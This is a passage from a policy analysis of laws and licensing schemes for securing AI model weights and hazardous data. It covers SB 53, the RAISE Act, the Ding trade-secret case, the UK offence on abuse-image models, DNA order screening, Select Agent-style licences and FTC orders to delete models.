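California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must describe the company's "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. The New York State Senate bill that amended the RAISE Act in 2026 contains the same requirement in almost the same words.

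Both laws cover foundation models, meaning models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, if their training used more than 10²⁶ operations. Fine-tuning counts towards the total. Only developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must publish a framework.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has a duty about weights | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
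| The duty | Adequate cybersecurity | Publish security practices and follow them | Publish security practices and follow them |
| Deadline for reporting a theft | Five days for a serious breach, under the Code | 15 days, if it causes death or injury | 72 hours, if it causes death or injury |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
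| Start date | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Neither American law sets a minimum level of security. A company complies if it publishes modest practices and follows them, but it can face a penalty if it promises to withstand state attackers and falls short. Cautious lawyers therefore have a reason to keep the promises vague. Public criticism might push companies to be more specific, but outsiders may not see enough to judge, because developers can redact details that would endanger their security. A developer that does so must explain the type of omission and keep the full text for five years.

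New York's RAISE Act exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they conduct academic research on AI. It also does not cover companies that only host or license other developers' models (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). A cloud company could therefore hold a copy of a developer's weights without any duty of its own under the Act. The developer's framework might require the developer to impose security terms on the host by contract.

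The reporting rules have a more serious weakness. In both states, a developer must report unauthorised access to its weights, or their removal, as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured as a result. A company that discovered a theft might not have to report it until someone used the stolen model to hurt people. The authorities would lose time they could have used to warn likely targets or look for the copy.

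Earlier drafts of the New York and California laws were stricter. The original New York State Senate bill counted theft or accidental release of weights as a safety incident if it provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments to SB 53 narrowed some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. The narrower wording spares officials from reports of trivial breaches, but a state could have done that by requiring reports only when weights leave the company's control.

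California prohibits developers from punishing employees who handle safety risks for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. An employee who knew that stolen weights posed such a danger could therefore alert the state's attorney general even if the company had no duty to report the theft. New York has no equivalent protection, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

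The penalties are small for companies of this size. New York originally allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster, but the amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.005% for one with $20 billion. The European maximum is 3%. Only the state attorney general can sue for New York's penalties, and they apply only to large frontier developers, although smaller frontier developers must also report incidents.

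New York also requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement naming their owners and contacts, and to renew it every two years. This could help officials find the companies they supervise. The state can charge a company $1,000 for each day it operates a covered model without a disclosure statement.

### Leaked weights and the Ding case

Two well-known leaks of model weights involved recipients of the weights, not break-ins at the developer. In 2023, somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online about a week after the company started giving them to approved researchers. In January 2024, the head of Mistral, a French developer, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked one of its models. Better security at Meta or Mistral would not necessarily have prevented either leak, because people outside the companies already had the weights. Managed access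 has the same weakness when recipients can download the weights.

The best-documented criminal case concerns trade secrets other than weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. According to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026), the material included designs for Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. Ding downloaded the material to his own computer in December 2023, shortly before resigning.

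A start-up in China had offered Ding the post of chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company there, Zhisuan, which proposed to develop systems for training large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, he had an intern scan his Google badge while he was in China so that he would appear to be at work.

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage, with a maximum of 15 years each, and seven of trade-secret theft, with a maximum of 10 years each. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions but let the trade-secret convictions stand. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that taking them would benefit the Chinese government.

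On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* adds that Ding must pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. The judge called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the judge went above the standard range of zero to six months because it did not fully reflect how serious the theft was. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement.

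In October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to the case, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* says that Ding was appealing his conviction.

The case shows how difficult the more serious charge can be to prove, because an insider may take files for his own start-up and look for government support later, as Ding did when he applied to a Chinese talent programme. One case can't establish what sentence a thief of weights would receive, and a court might value a leading model much more highly than chip designs.

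Ding's files also fall outside the duties on weights. RAND has since extended its five levels to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge behind AI systems, which it considers much harder to contain than weights. A company can keep its weights in a few secure buildings, but its engineers need the design knowledge to do their jobs and take some of it with them when they leave.

Trade-secret law applies more broadly than any of the duties to protect weights. It can cover chip designs, a private dataset or the weights of a small biology model, regardless of training compute, as long as the secret has economic value and its owner took reasonable steps to keep it. This gives companies some reason to invest in security. But the law protects commercial interests, so it might not help a university that keeps a hazardous dataset with no commercial value.

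### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation lets a rival copy much of a model's ability from its answers alone. SL5 defences would not stop this, because the developer sells those answers to customers.

The copy is usually imperfect. It learns most about the subjects the rival asked about, and it may lack abilities that the answers didn't reveal. It can still save the rival a large part of the original research cost. The original developer can forbid this kind of copying in its terms of service and close accounts that collect answers in bulk, but a rival could spread its requests over many accounts.

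The American security laws do little about distilled models. According to the National Law Review, an earlier version of New York's definition covered models made by distillation as well as those above the compute threshold. The amended definition counts only training compute. A company that distils a leading model into one trained with 10²⁴ operations would therefore have no duty under either state's law to protect the new model, even if its most dangerous abilities came from a model whose developer had to secure its weights.

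## Rules written for one technology, and the case for and against generic ones

The duties to protect weights bind a few large developers, so they don't cover someone who downloads a small image model and fine-tunes it at home to make sexual images of children. British law already banned making, possessing or sharing such images, including AI-generated ones, but it did not ban the fine-tuned models. According to the UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, offenders train ordinary models on abuse images or on the likeness of one child, then sell the models to other offenders. One anonymous webpage linked to models of 128 named victims.

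### What a prosecutor must prove

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence to close this gap, with separate versions for England and Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland. The Act makes it a crime to make or adapt "a thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images, or in helping to create them. It is also a crime to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. A prosecutor has to prove what the defendant did and what the thing was for, but not that the model ever produced an illegal image.

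The offence doesn't mention AI. A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service, so it could be a file of weights or a website that runs a model for paying customers. It might also be a dataset prepared for fine-tuning, though a court would have to decide that.

The words "made or adapted for use" separate these models from an ordinary image model that somebody misuses. The government says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers", but the Act contains no exemption for developers as such, so they depend on the "made or adapted" wording. The maker of a general image model should be safe. A harder case is a hobbyist who fine-tunes a model for adult pornography, learns that customers use it to make illegal images, and keeps selling it.

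A person who possessed or supplied such a model has a defence if they can prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. Someone who received it without asking can instead prove that they didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. There are also defences for criminal investigations, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the communications regulator. A website operator that unknowingly stores a user's model commits no offence if it promptly removes or blocks the file after learning what the file is.

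The maximum sentence is five years in prison, a fine, or both. If a company commits the offence, any director or manager who consented to it is guilty too.

### Authorised testers

A ban on these models could make it a crime for a developer to test whether its own model can produce abuse images. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), written while the Act was still a bill, describes how this legal risk stopped companies from finding out when their safeguards had failed.

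The government responded with a power for ministers to create a defence for authorised testers. Under the memorandum, a minister could attach conditions to each authorisation, charge fees to recover the costs, and suspend or withdraw permission. Breaking a condition could be a crime punishable only by a fine. Parliament would have to approve the regulations that set up the scheme, but not each tester. The power also covers tests for extreme pornography and for intimate images made without consent.

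This is very close to an access licence, even though it is part of a law about one kind of image. A government that bans a dangerous tool outright will usually still need to license the people who study it.

### A law without a start date

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, and a first group of its provisions came into force on 29 June, according to a guide by the law firm DWF. On 25 August, the official text still marked the offence as not in force, with no date appointed. It will come into force when the Secretary of State sets a date by regulations.

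In the meantime the problem has grown. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that looks for child sexual abuse material online, found 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in the whole of 2025, as Pandey reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. These numbers partly reflect how hard the charity looked. We also can't judge from them whether the offence works, because prosecution wasn't yet possible and so couldn't have deterred anyone.

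### Checking a DNA order

DNA order screening applies much later, when someone tries to turn a design into a molecule. Many biologists buy synthetic DNA from companies instead of making it. The customer sends the sequence they want, and the company's software compares it with known sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins.

Comparing only the letters of a DNA order is not enough, because two quite different stretches of DNA can produce exactly the same protein. Cells read DNA three letters at a time, and most of the amino acids that make up proteins have more than one three-letter code. Better software also translates the order into a protein sequence and compares that.

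A staff member reviews each close match, checking who the customer is and why they placed the order. This matters because most alarms are false. If a company handles 100,000 orders a year and its software wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, staff will have about 1,000 harmless orders to clear and may go years without seeing a dangerous one.

Because the source of the design doesn't matter, screening still helps when the relevant data are already public.

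DNA screening software looks for resemblance to known threats. The Microsoft study of redesigned toxins showed that AI can produce versions the software misses, at least until someone updates it. Screening also needs nearly every supplier to take part, including the makers of machines that print DNA in a customer's own laboratory.

### The American and British positions on screening

In the United States, the White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) made it a condition of federal life-science funding that researchers buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that screen. A supplier with no federally funded customers could therefore ignore it.

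The framework was due to get stricter in October 2026. Suppliers would then check stretches of 50 letters instead of 200, and look for any sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even if it didn't come from an organism on a regulated list. In May 2025, before either change took effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework.

Britain has relied on voluntary guidance since 2024. In August 2026, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*, said ministers were considering legally requiring suppliers to verify that their customers were legitimate and to tell the authorities about worrying orders. This would be done either in new legislation on biological weapons or by amending existing law. The report relied on unnamed sources and described options, so it is weak evidence of what the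 government will put to Parliament.

Ministers were also considering whether to intervene in partnerships between AI companies and academic institutions that hold large genome datasets. This would control access to data, and a government could easily want it as well as screening. British screening rules would be less effective on their own, because a customer could order from a supplier abroad.

### Whether the rule survives new technology

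The usual case for generic controls is first that they last longer. The underlying principle, which lawyers call technological neutrality, is roughly that a law should not favour or depend on one technical design. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) assess the EU's AI Act against this principle in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, written for the regulation think tank CERRE.

Meyers and colleagues say the Act began with a neutral definition of AI systems and regulated them according to context. When ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations, legislators added a second set of rules for general-purpose models and used training compute to identify the models covered. Meyers and colleagues regard this as a significant departure from neutrality. They want the AI Office to reconsider the thresholds, because developers can now get strong abilities from distillation, fine-tuning or small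 specialised models, and training compute may soon be a poor guide to risk.

Amazon and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the project, and both have a commercial interest in how Europe regulates large models. The criticism is still sound, and it fits the case of biological tools, which the 10²⁶ threshold in the American weights rule would not have covered.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, gives an example from general-purpose AI. OpenAI's o1 model, released in 2024, improved its answers by spending longer on each question, which does not count as training compute. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, but would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a Californian bill vetoed that year.

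They also show how hard it has become to count compute. A lawmaker would have to decide whether to include failed training runs or the compute used to write synthetic training data, and when training ends if a model keeps learning after release. States could decide these questions differently, so the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in another.

Compute thresholds are generic across fields, but they have become outdated. A trigger based on data should last longer. Gupta, Walker and colleagues argue in *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) that small models can match much larger ones when trained on sufficiently specific data, and that policymakers should therefore look at the size and content of datasets. For example, a rule on measurements of how viruses escape antibodies would still make sense if developers stopped using neural networks.

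But the British offence should last just as well, because it names one harmful use and leaves the technology almost completely unspecified. DNA screening also works for any kind of model, although suppliers have to keep improving the software. Durability is therefore a reason to keep technical detail out of the conditions that trigger a law, but not much of a reason to prefer a law that covers many fields.

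### From a list of pathogens to a test of consequences

American research policy changed in the same direction in July 2026. Homeland Security Newswire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* summarises a new federal policy on high-risk life-science research. Researchers, their institutions and federal agencies must now consider the potential consequences of the work instead of relying on a limited list of pathogens. They must identify and assess the highest-risk projects before the government funds them.

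The policy governs experiments, not AI models, but it is a useful test of the general argument. A rule based on consequences can immediately cover a newly discovered or engineered virus that no existing list could have included. Such a rule also applies before the dangerous data exist, so there is nothing to recall.

Generic rules leave more uncertainty than lists about what is covered. A scientist can look up a name on a list in a minute, while two careful committees could read the same proposal and disagree about its likely consequences. The capability-based tiers proposed for pathogen data have the same weakness.

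The best approach is probably to base the rule on the consequences of the research and to publish examples of research that does and doesn't qualify. Officials would have to keep the examples up to date, which involves some of the same work as maintaining a list, but the rule would still cover a virus they hadn't yet added.

### Uses that nobody predicted

A rule for one use can't deal with a use legislators never considered. Parliament has already met this problem in the Crime and Policing Act, which has both the child abuse offence and, as DWF notes, provisions on tools that generate, or claim to generate, intimate images. Neither would apply to a model that clones voices for fraud.

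Access controls have the advantage of preventing even uses that nobody predicted, because a person can't use a dataset they can't get. This is a good argument for controlling new pathogen data, since scientists are still finding out what models can learn from it.

It works much less well for abuse images. A compute threshold would miss the models because fine-tuning needs so little computing. A rule on the type of data also falls short, because offenders train models on abuse images even though possessing them is already a crime, which is the strictest access control possible. To imitate a particular child, they may only need ordinary family photographs, and no sensible government would require a licence for those.

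A capability test has the opposite fault, because it would restrict a great deal of ordinary software. Many general image models could probably produce illegal images once somebody had removed the guardrails. The models that Parliament wanted to ban differ in the purpose for which somebody made or adapted them, and the specific offence tests for that purpose directly.

### Acting early or waiting for better evidence

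Supporters also favour generic controls because they apply before harm occurs, but both of the specific rules do too. The British offence applies once somebody has adapted a model, even if it has never produced an image. DNA screening applies before the customer has the molecule.

An early control prevents more of the later steps, but the people who run it know less. A board grading a dataset has to predict what a future model might learn from it, while a DNA supplier can see the sequence being ordered and ask the customer what it is for. I don't think the later check is worse, but it leaves little room for error because the supplier may be the last person able to stop the order.

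Some harms have no late check like DNA screening. Someone can use a model to find a software flaw and attack a network, or to make an abuse image, without a laboratory or a specialist supplier. For these harms, a government has to act on the model, the user or the resulting crime, and it would learn very little from the success of DNA screening about which to choose.

### Whether the thing has an honest use

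Critics of generic controls are often right that they restrict harmless work. NIH restricts every generative model trained on its controlled genomes, including those that leak none of that data. A specific rule can be much narrower. The British offence can carry a five-year sentence for possession alone because hardly anyone has a good reason to own the models it covers, and the testing scheme should cover those who do.

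The same approach would fail for EVEScape, the tool for predicting immune escape, because its developers made it for scientific work. If the offence depended on what the tool was made for, nobody would be guilty of possessing it, even someone who intended to make a virus more dangerous. Basing the offence on what the tool could do would make every vaccine laboratory that used it guilty.

The decision on a tool like that has to depend on who wants it and why, and an access licence can take account of both. A possession offence is better suited to material with almost no honest use. This distinction seems to me more useful than the one between generic and specific rules, and it explains why the best control for pathogen data may be the wrong one for abuse images.

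Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules about uses of AI can be more burdensome than rules about models. Every business that uses AI in the regulated way has to comply, and there may be far more of these businesses than there are model developers.

### Copies that are already public

Unlike a licence, an offence of possession applies to people who already have a copy. The British offence will also give hosting sites a strong reason to delete these models, because a site that knows it is storing one loses its legal protection if it doesn't act promptly.

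This gives the police grounds to prosecute the holder of a copy without having to prove where the model came from or whether anyone broke a contract. But they still have to find each copy, usually on a private computer.

Such an offence would be absurd for public viral sequences, because thousands of laboratories use them every day. Screening is better protection because it keeps the data public while making it harder to turn a dangerous design into DNA.

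### One regulator or several

A single generic system might be cheaper to run. One office could check a scientist's identity once, keep one register of approved institutions and share secure computers between fields. Applicants would have fewer forms to fill in.

It would be much harder for one office to make all the decisions, because judging whether a virologist needs a dataset takes different knowledge from judging whether a company can safely test an image model for illegal outputs. Even within the life sciences, the American research policy of July 2026 divides responsibility between researchers, institutions and funding agencies. A government could share identity checks and computers across fields while leaving each decision to people who understand the field.

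Several regulators can leave gaps between them, though. A university might satisfy the agency that funds its experiments, then use the results to train a model that no regulator had expected. Someone needs the job of looking for such cases.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid much of this argument by regulating large AI developers as organisations. The rules would apply to a company based on, for example, its total yearly spending on AI research or computing. In the United States, that would cover roughly five to ten firms. Regulators could examine everything these firms do that creates risk, including how they protect secret training methods and whether an employee could sabotage their safety systems.

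A company's spending is a good way to decide who should protect frontier weights, because it is easier to measure than the compute behind each model and harder to rearrange to stay below a threshold. The California and New York laws partly follow this approach by combining a revenue test with a compute test.

A threshold based on research spending is a poor way to decide who may have specialised data. An offender with a fine-tuned image model spends almost nothing on research. A small virology laboratory with dangerous measurements would fall far below the threshold, as would most DNA suppliers. Ball and Ramakrishnan set aside narrow systems that perform one task, and propose their approach for frontier developers alongside other kinds of rule.

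### Different rules for different steps

The two approaches need not compete, because they can apply to different steps between an experiment and a harmful act. China's draft export list already mixes them. For biology and for abuse images, a sensible division would look something like this:

| Step | Generic access control | Specific rule |
|---|---|---|
| Planning an experiment | Review of its likely consequences | Ban on particular work, if the danger is clear |
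| Sharing the data | Checks that depend on what a model could learn | Existing bans on possessing abuse images |
| Sharing a trained model | Licence for models trained on restricted data | Offence for models made to produce abuse images |
| Making the physical material | None | Screening of DNA orders |

Combining controls helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an access control stops half of the people who want to make a dangerous molecule, and that DNA screening on its own would stop 80% of them. If the failures are independent, the share who get past both is:

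(1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.8) = 0.1

So 10% would succeed. But both checks rely heavily on whether a person seems to belong to a respectable institution, so an impostor with convincing documents might pass both. In the worst case, everyone who passes the screening would also pass the access control, and 20% would succeed, the same as with screening alone.

A government that wants the benefit of two layers should therefore make them check different things. The data provider could examine the research project and monitor how the user handles the data, while the DNA supplier focuses on the sequence and confirms the order with someone else at the customer's institution. Sharing one identity check would save money, but an impostor would then have only one to defeat.

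## How licences and penalties for breach could work

Most of the controls described so far require someone's permission. They differ in who grants it, what the grantor checks, and what happens to someone who breaks the terms. The last row of the table adds the Federal Select Agent Program, which licenses American laboratories to hold dangerous pathogens and toxins.

| Case | Who grants access | What they check | Does it cover derived models? | How anyone audits use | Sanction |
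|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH genomic data | Committees of NIH staff | Purpose, participants' consent, institution | Yes, generative ones | Annual reports, few inspections | Loss of access |
| UK Biobank | The charity | Project and institution | Under review | Platform controls, scans for leaks | Ban |
| Justice Department rule on bulk data | The department | The transaction and the buyer | If users could extract the data | Yearly audits that companies commission | Fines, prison |
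| Proposed upper tiers for pathogen data | Operators of secure facilities | Identity, institution, project | Yes, for high-hazard data | Logs and monitoring | None proposed |
| OpenAI's biology access | OpenAI | The organisation, its controls and its research | Customers never receive weights | Monitoring, demands for documents | Loss of access |
| American weights rule, never enforced | Department of Commerce | Recipient's headquarters and security | Above a compute allowance | Yearly outside assessment | Fines, export ban, prison |
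| China's draft export rules | Ministry of Commerce | Training data, compute, size or rank | Yes, on export | Registration; inspections unclear | Confiscation, fines, prosecution |
| Federal Select Agent Program | Two federal departments | Premises, planned work, people's records | No, only physical material | Government inspections, some unannounced | Suspension, revocation, fines, prison |

Heavy penalties rarely come with close monitoring. The Justice Department can seek prison sentences but relies on audits that companies pay for. UK Biobank scans for leaks every day, but the only penalty it can impose is closing accounts. The Select Agent Program has both government inspections and criminal penalties, which makes it the best working model for a strict licence, although it does not cover data or AI models.

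### The Select Agent Program

Select agents are pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax bacteria, Ebola virus and ricin, that could severely threaten people, animals or plants. An organisation that wants to hold them applies to the health or agriculture department, listing the agents, the people who will handle them, the work and the rooms. Officials inspect the site before they issue a certificate, which lasts at most three years and permits only the work it describes.

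The organisation must also have a Responsible Official, who is accountable for its compliance. Under the federal registration rules (eCFR, 2005), an organisation that loses its Responsible Official may keep its agents only if it appoints a replacement who has passed the same security check.

Everyone with access to select agents needs a security risk assessment, in which the FBI searches electronic records. eCFR's *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments* defines access to include anyone who can gain possession of an agent, even if that person never handles it.

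The Federal Select Agent Program reported that 230 organisations and 8,902 people had approval at the end of 2024. During the year it turned away 18 people, about one for every 234 approvals it granted. Seven were in the country unlawfully, six had been convicted of serious crimes and three used illegal drugs. Four people appealed and none succeeded. A records check reveals little about someone who means harm but has a clean record.

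The programme can be slow. Twelve of the 15 new applications that officials considered in 2024 dated from earlier years, including two from 2019. Applicants may cause some of the delay, because a laboratory has to be ready before an inspector can approve it.

Officials carried out 196 inspections that year. When they find a serious problem, they can agree a corrective plan with the laboratory, suspend all or part of its registration, or revoke it. They can also refer the case for civil penalties, which the Federal Select Agent Program reserves for serious violations such as knowingly giving false information. The maximum penalty per violation is $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation. *Enforcement of Select Agent and Toxin Regulations*, published by CDC, the public health agency that helps run the programme, also lists criminal penalties of up to five years in prison.

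Inspections rarely lead to suspension, revocation or penalties. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program made no suspensions or revocations and referred one organisation for possible penalties. An older internal CDC review called the enforcement options "limited and difficult to scale" to what inspectors found. The programme's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* now explains how officials match the response to the seriousness of a finding.

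The size of a penalty is still hard to predict. In August 2017, two laboratories settled claims that each had given access to an unapproved person who turned out to be legally barred. HHS-OIG's *Michigan Laboratory Settles Case Involving Select Agent Regulations* (2017) reports a payment of $55,000, and its *Utah Laboratory Settles Case Involving Select Agent Regulations* (2017) reports one of $250,000 a day later. These notices from the health department's inspector general don't explain the difference. The largest settlement in HHS-OIG's *Select Agents and Toxins Archive* is $1 million, which a Texas university agreed to pay in 2008 over numerous violations. Organisations that settled denied liability, so the rules weren't tested in court in these cases.

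Since 2003, work in registered laboratories has caused no deaths among staff and no known illness among the public. It is less clear how well the programme would protect data. Laboratories reported nine losses in 2024. They recovered one, and the other eight were record-keeping problems, which suggests that regular stock checks pick up even small discrepancies. But a stock check would not detect the copying of a file, because the original stays in place.

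### Classifying a dataset and applying to use it

The example licence below is invented, but most of its parts come from existing systems. In the example, a public institute plans to measure how thousands of variants of a virus escape antibodies. The virus belongs to a family that could cause a human pandemic. A vaccine company with 40 employees wants to train a model on the results.

The institute classifies the data before the first experiment, as Bloomfield and colleagues propose, and a regional committee has 30 business days to confirm or change the classification. This deadline is realistic for routine cases. In 2025 the Federal Select Agent Program issued inspection reports in an average of 19 business days and met a 30-day target for 88% of them. Predicting what a model could learn is harder than writing up an inspection, so the committee would pass difficult cases to a national board.

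If the committee misses its deadline, the data shouldn't become public by default, because nobody could take them back. The case should go straight to the board while the institute continues its work. The institute could appeal against the classification to a body independent of the committee and the board.

The Select Agent Program has a way to correct a classification that is too strict. A laboratory can ask officials to exclude a weakened strain from the rules, and the officials publish each exclusion so that others can rely on it. A data board could also publish its decisions, so that the next laboratory with a similar dataset wouldn't have to argue the case again.

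The company then applies in two stages. It registers once as an organisation, naming a responsible official and describing its security. It then applies separately for each project, so a second project would need no new check of the company.

### People, project and computers

The licence names each person who could reach the data. Under the Select Agent Program's definition of access, that includes the system administrator as well as the biologists. Each person has a records check every three years. Because a clean record proves little, the reviewers also ask someone outside the project team to confirm what each person does and why they need access.

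The project conditions must allow for changes in the research. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program approved 551 changes to existing descriptions of work, or about 2.4 for each registered organisation. Machine learning changes faster than laboratory work, and a company might try ten model designs in a month. The licence should therefore let the company change the design freely, but require approval before it adds another virus family or trains the model to predict a different property.

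The company sends its code to a trusted research environment and never downloads the measurements. Bloomfield and colleagues would cut this environment off from incoming internet traffic and control which software users install. They also suggest storing processed summaries instead of raw sequences where the research allows it. They note that existing facilities have shown the approach can work on a large scale, but have not shown that it can work for large AI training runs.

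The company can take out individual vaccine designs once a checker has screened them for dangerous sequences, but nobody can screen model weights that way.

### The clause on derived weights

The licence would cover any model the company trains on the restricted data, and any model that somebody trains on that model's outputs. China's draft doesn't clearly address the second case, known as distillation. These models would stay in the facility unless the board excluded them. A published accuracy score or a single vaccine design wouldn't count as a derived model, but a large set of the model's predictions would need approval before it left the facility, since someone could train on it.

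A clause this broad would also cover harmless models, so the company needs a way to have a model exempted. It could train a second version without the restricted data and compare the two on tests the board chooses. If the original did no better at any dangerous task, the board could exempt it. The comparison is affordable for small models like those Maiwald and colleagues trained.

As with filtered models, ordinary tests may miss hidden knowledge. A mistaken release would be permanent, so the testers should also examine the model's internal activity and try fine-tuning it before the board decides. If the model failed, the company could still offer predictions through a monitored API.

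Whoever receives a released model needs terms they can understand, so the board should publish the kind of standard licence that people told Carter and Butchello they wanted.

### From logging to revocation

The facility logs every job and every file that leaves. It can also plant decoys, realistic but false records that no legitimate project should need. Staff get an early warning if someone opens a decoy, and they know where the leak began if one turns up for sale. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that a badly designed decoy could end up in legitimate research, which would be a serious fault in a vaccine project.

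The company must report a suspected breach within 24 hours, the deadline that NIH and OpenAI already use. It must report any unauthorised copy of the weights, even if nobody has been harmed. The Select Agent Program similarly requires laboratories to report a missing agent even if they later find it.

The company sends a short progress report each year, and the reviewers repeat the full check every three years. In an outbreak, officials could speed up the checks on new staff, as the eCFR rules already allow for select agents in a public health emergency.

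For a minor breach, such as late paperwork, the board agrees a plan with the company to fix it. For a serious one, it suspends access immediately and hears the company's side afterwards. Revoking access is simple while the data and weights remain in the facility, because staff can close the account. It would be much harder after an approved download. UK Biobank is still waiting for about 700 institutions to confirm that they have deleted their copies.

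| Step | Precedent | Least tested part | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification and appeal | Select agent exclusions | Grading data by what a model could learn | Government |
| Application | NIH requests, select agent registration | Little | Government for review, company for paperwork |
| Checks on people | FBI records checks | Detecting harmful intent | Government |
| Secure computing | OpenSAFELY, All of Us | Large training runs on hazardous data | Government to build, users towards running costs |
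| Derived weights | NIH's notice on generative models | Tests for releasing a model | Company for the comparison, government for checking it |
| Logging | NIH's All of Us alerts | Decoys in biological data | Facility |
| Incident reports and renewal | NIH, Select Agent Program | Noticing that someone has copied weights | Company |
| Revocation | Bans by UK Biobank | Proving that no copy remains | Company |

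User fees alone would probably shut out small laboratories. Suppose a facility with enough chips costs $10 million a year to run and 50 groups split the cost equally. Each would owe $200,000 a year on top of its scientists' salaries. Public funds should cover most of the cost, since the public gets the protection, and companies should pay higher fees than universities.

### Ordering a company to delete its model

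Bloomfield and colleagues propose no penalties for breaking their rules, so penalties would have to come from elsewhere. One option specific to AI is to make companies delete their models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, has required this, along with deletion of the data used to train them.

Everalbum, a photo storage app company, settled with the FTC in 2021. The agency alleged that the company had misled users about facial recognition and kept photos after people closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the photos it should not have kept and the models it had developed with users' pictures. In *Destruction Emerges as a Powerful Enforcement Measure for AI*, Feigelson, Gesser and colleagues took an early order of this kind as a sign that regulators would not hesitate to require a company to delete a model.

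In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled claims that a diet app had collected data from children under 13 without their parents' proper consent. They agreed to destroy any algorithms derived from the data and to pay $1.5 million. In 2023 the FTC banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, after the technology wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. Rite Aid also had to delete the images and the algorithms built from them, and to tell other companies holding them to do the same.

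Making a company delete a model can remove what it gained by breaking the rules, which is valuable when the regulator can't impose a fine. Deletion is less of a deterrent when the model is small. If fine-tuning cost $79, a company that secretly kept the data could rebuild the model in an afternoon, so a deletion order has to cover the data as well.

In a newer case, the FTC settled with the dating site OkCupid and its parent company in March 2026 without a deletion order. OkCupid had given nearly three million users' photos to Clarifai, a facial recognition company, in 2014. Biometric Update's *FTC order bars OkCupid from misleading users about biometric data sharing* reports that the settlement imposed a permanent ban on misrepresenting privacy practices and ten years of compliance duties, but no civil penalty. A former FTC official complained in The New Republic's *Trump’s FTC Settles With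 Match Over Nightmare Dating App Case* that the agency had let Clarifai keep its models.

Clarifai deleted the photos and models anyway, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny*. On 7 April it certified to the FTC that it had deleted the photos, which it had received about 12 years earlier, and on 16 April it told a member of Congress that it had deleted the models too. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing and had no power to fine anyone for the violations it alleged. Clarifai did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models it had deleted or how long they had been in use.

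The FTC may now order deletion less often. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, quote Commissioner Mark Meador, who said that people see such orders as "the more extreme measures". The agency has also set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* reads this as part of a shift towards requiring evidence of consumer harm. A licensing law should give the data board its own power to order deletion rather than rely on the FTC's general powers.

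Even a willing regulator can only order the companies in its case to delete what they hold. Rite Aid could tell other companies to delete their copies, but an AI developer's customer abroad might ignore such an instruction, and an employee might have a copy that nobody knows about. If the developer has posted the weights for download, the order won't cover almost any of the copies. It also won't remove a model that someone else has distilled from the original. An inspector can't prove that a company has deleted every copy, even if the company certifies that it has.

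### How large a fine would have to be

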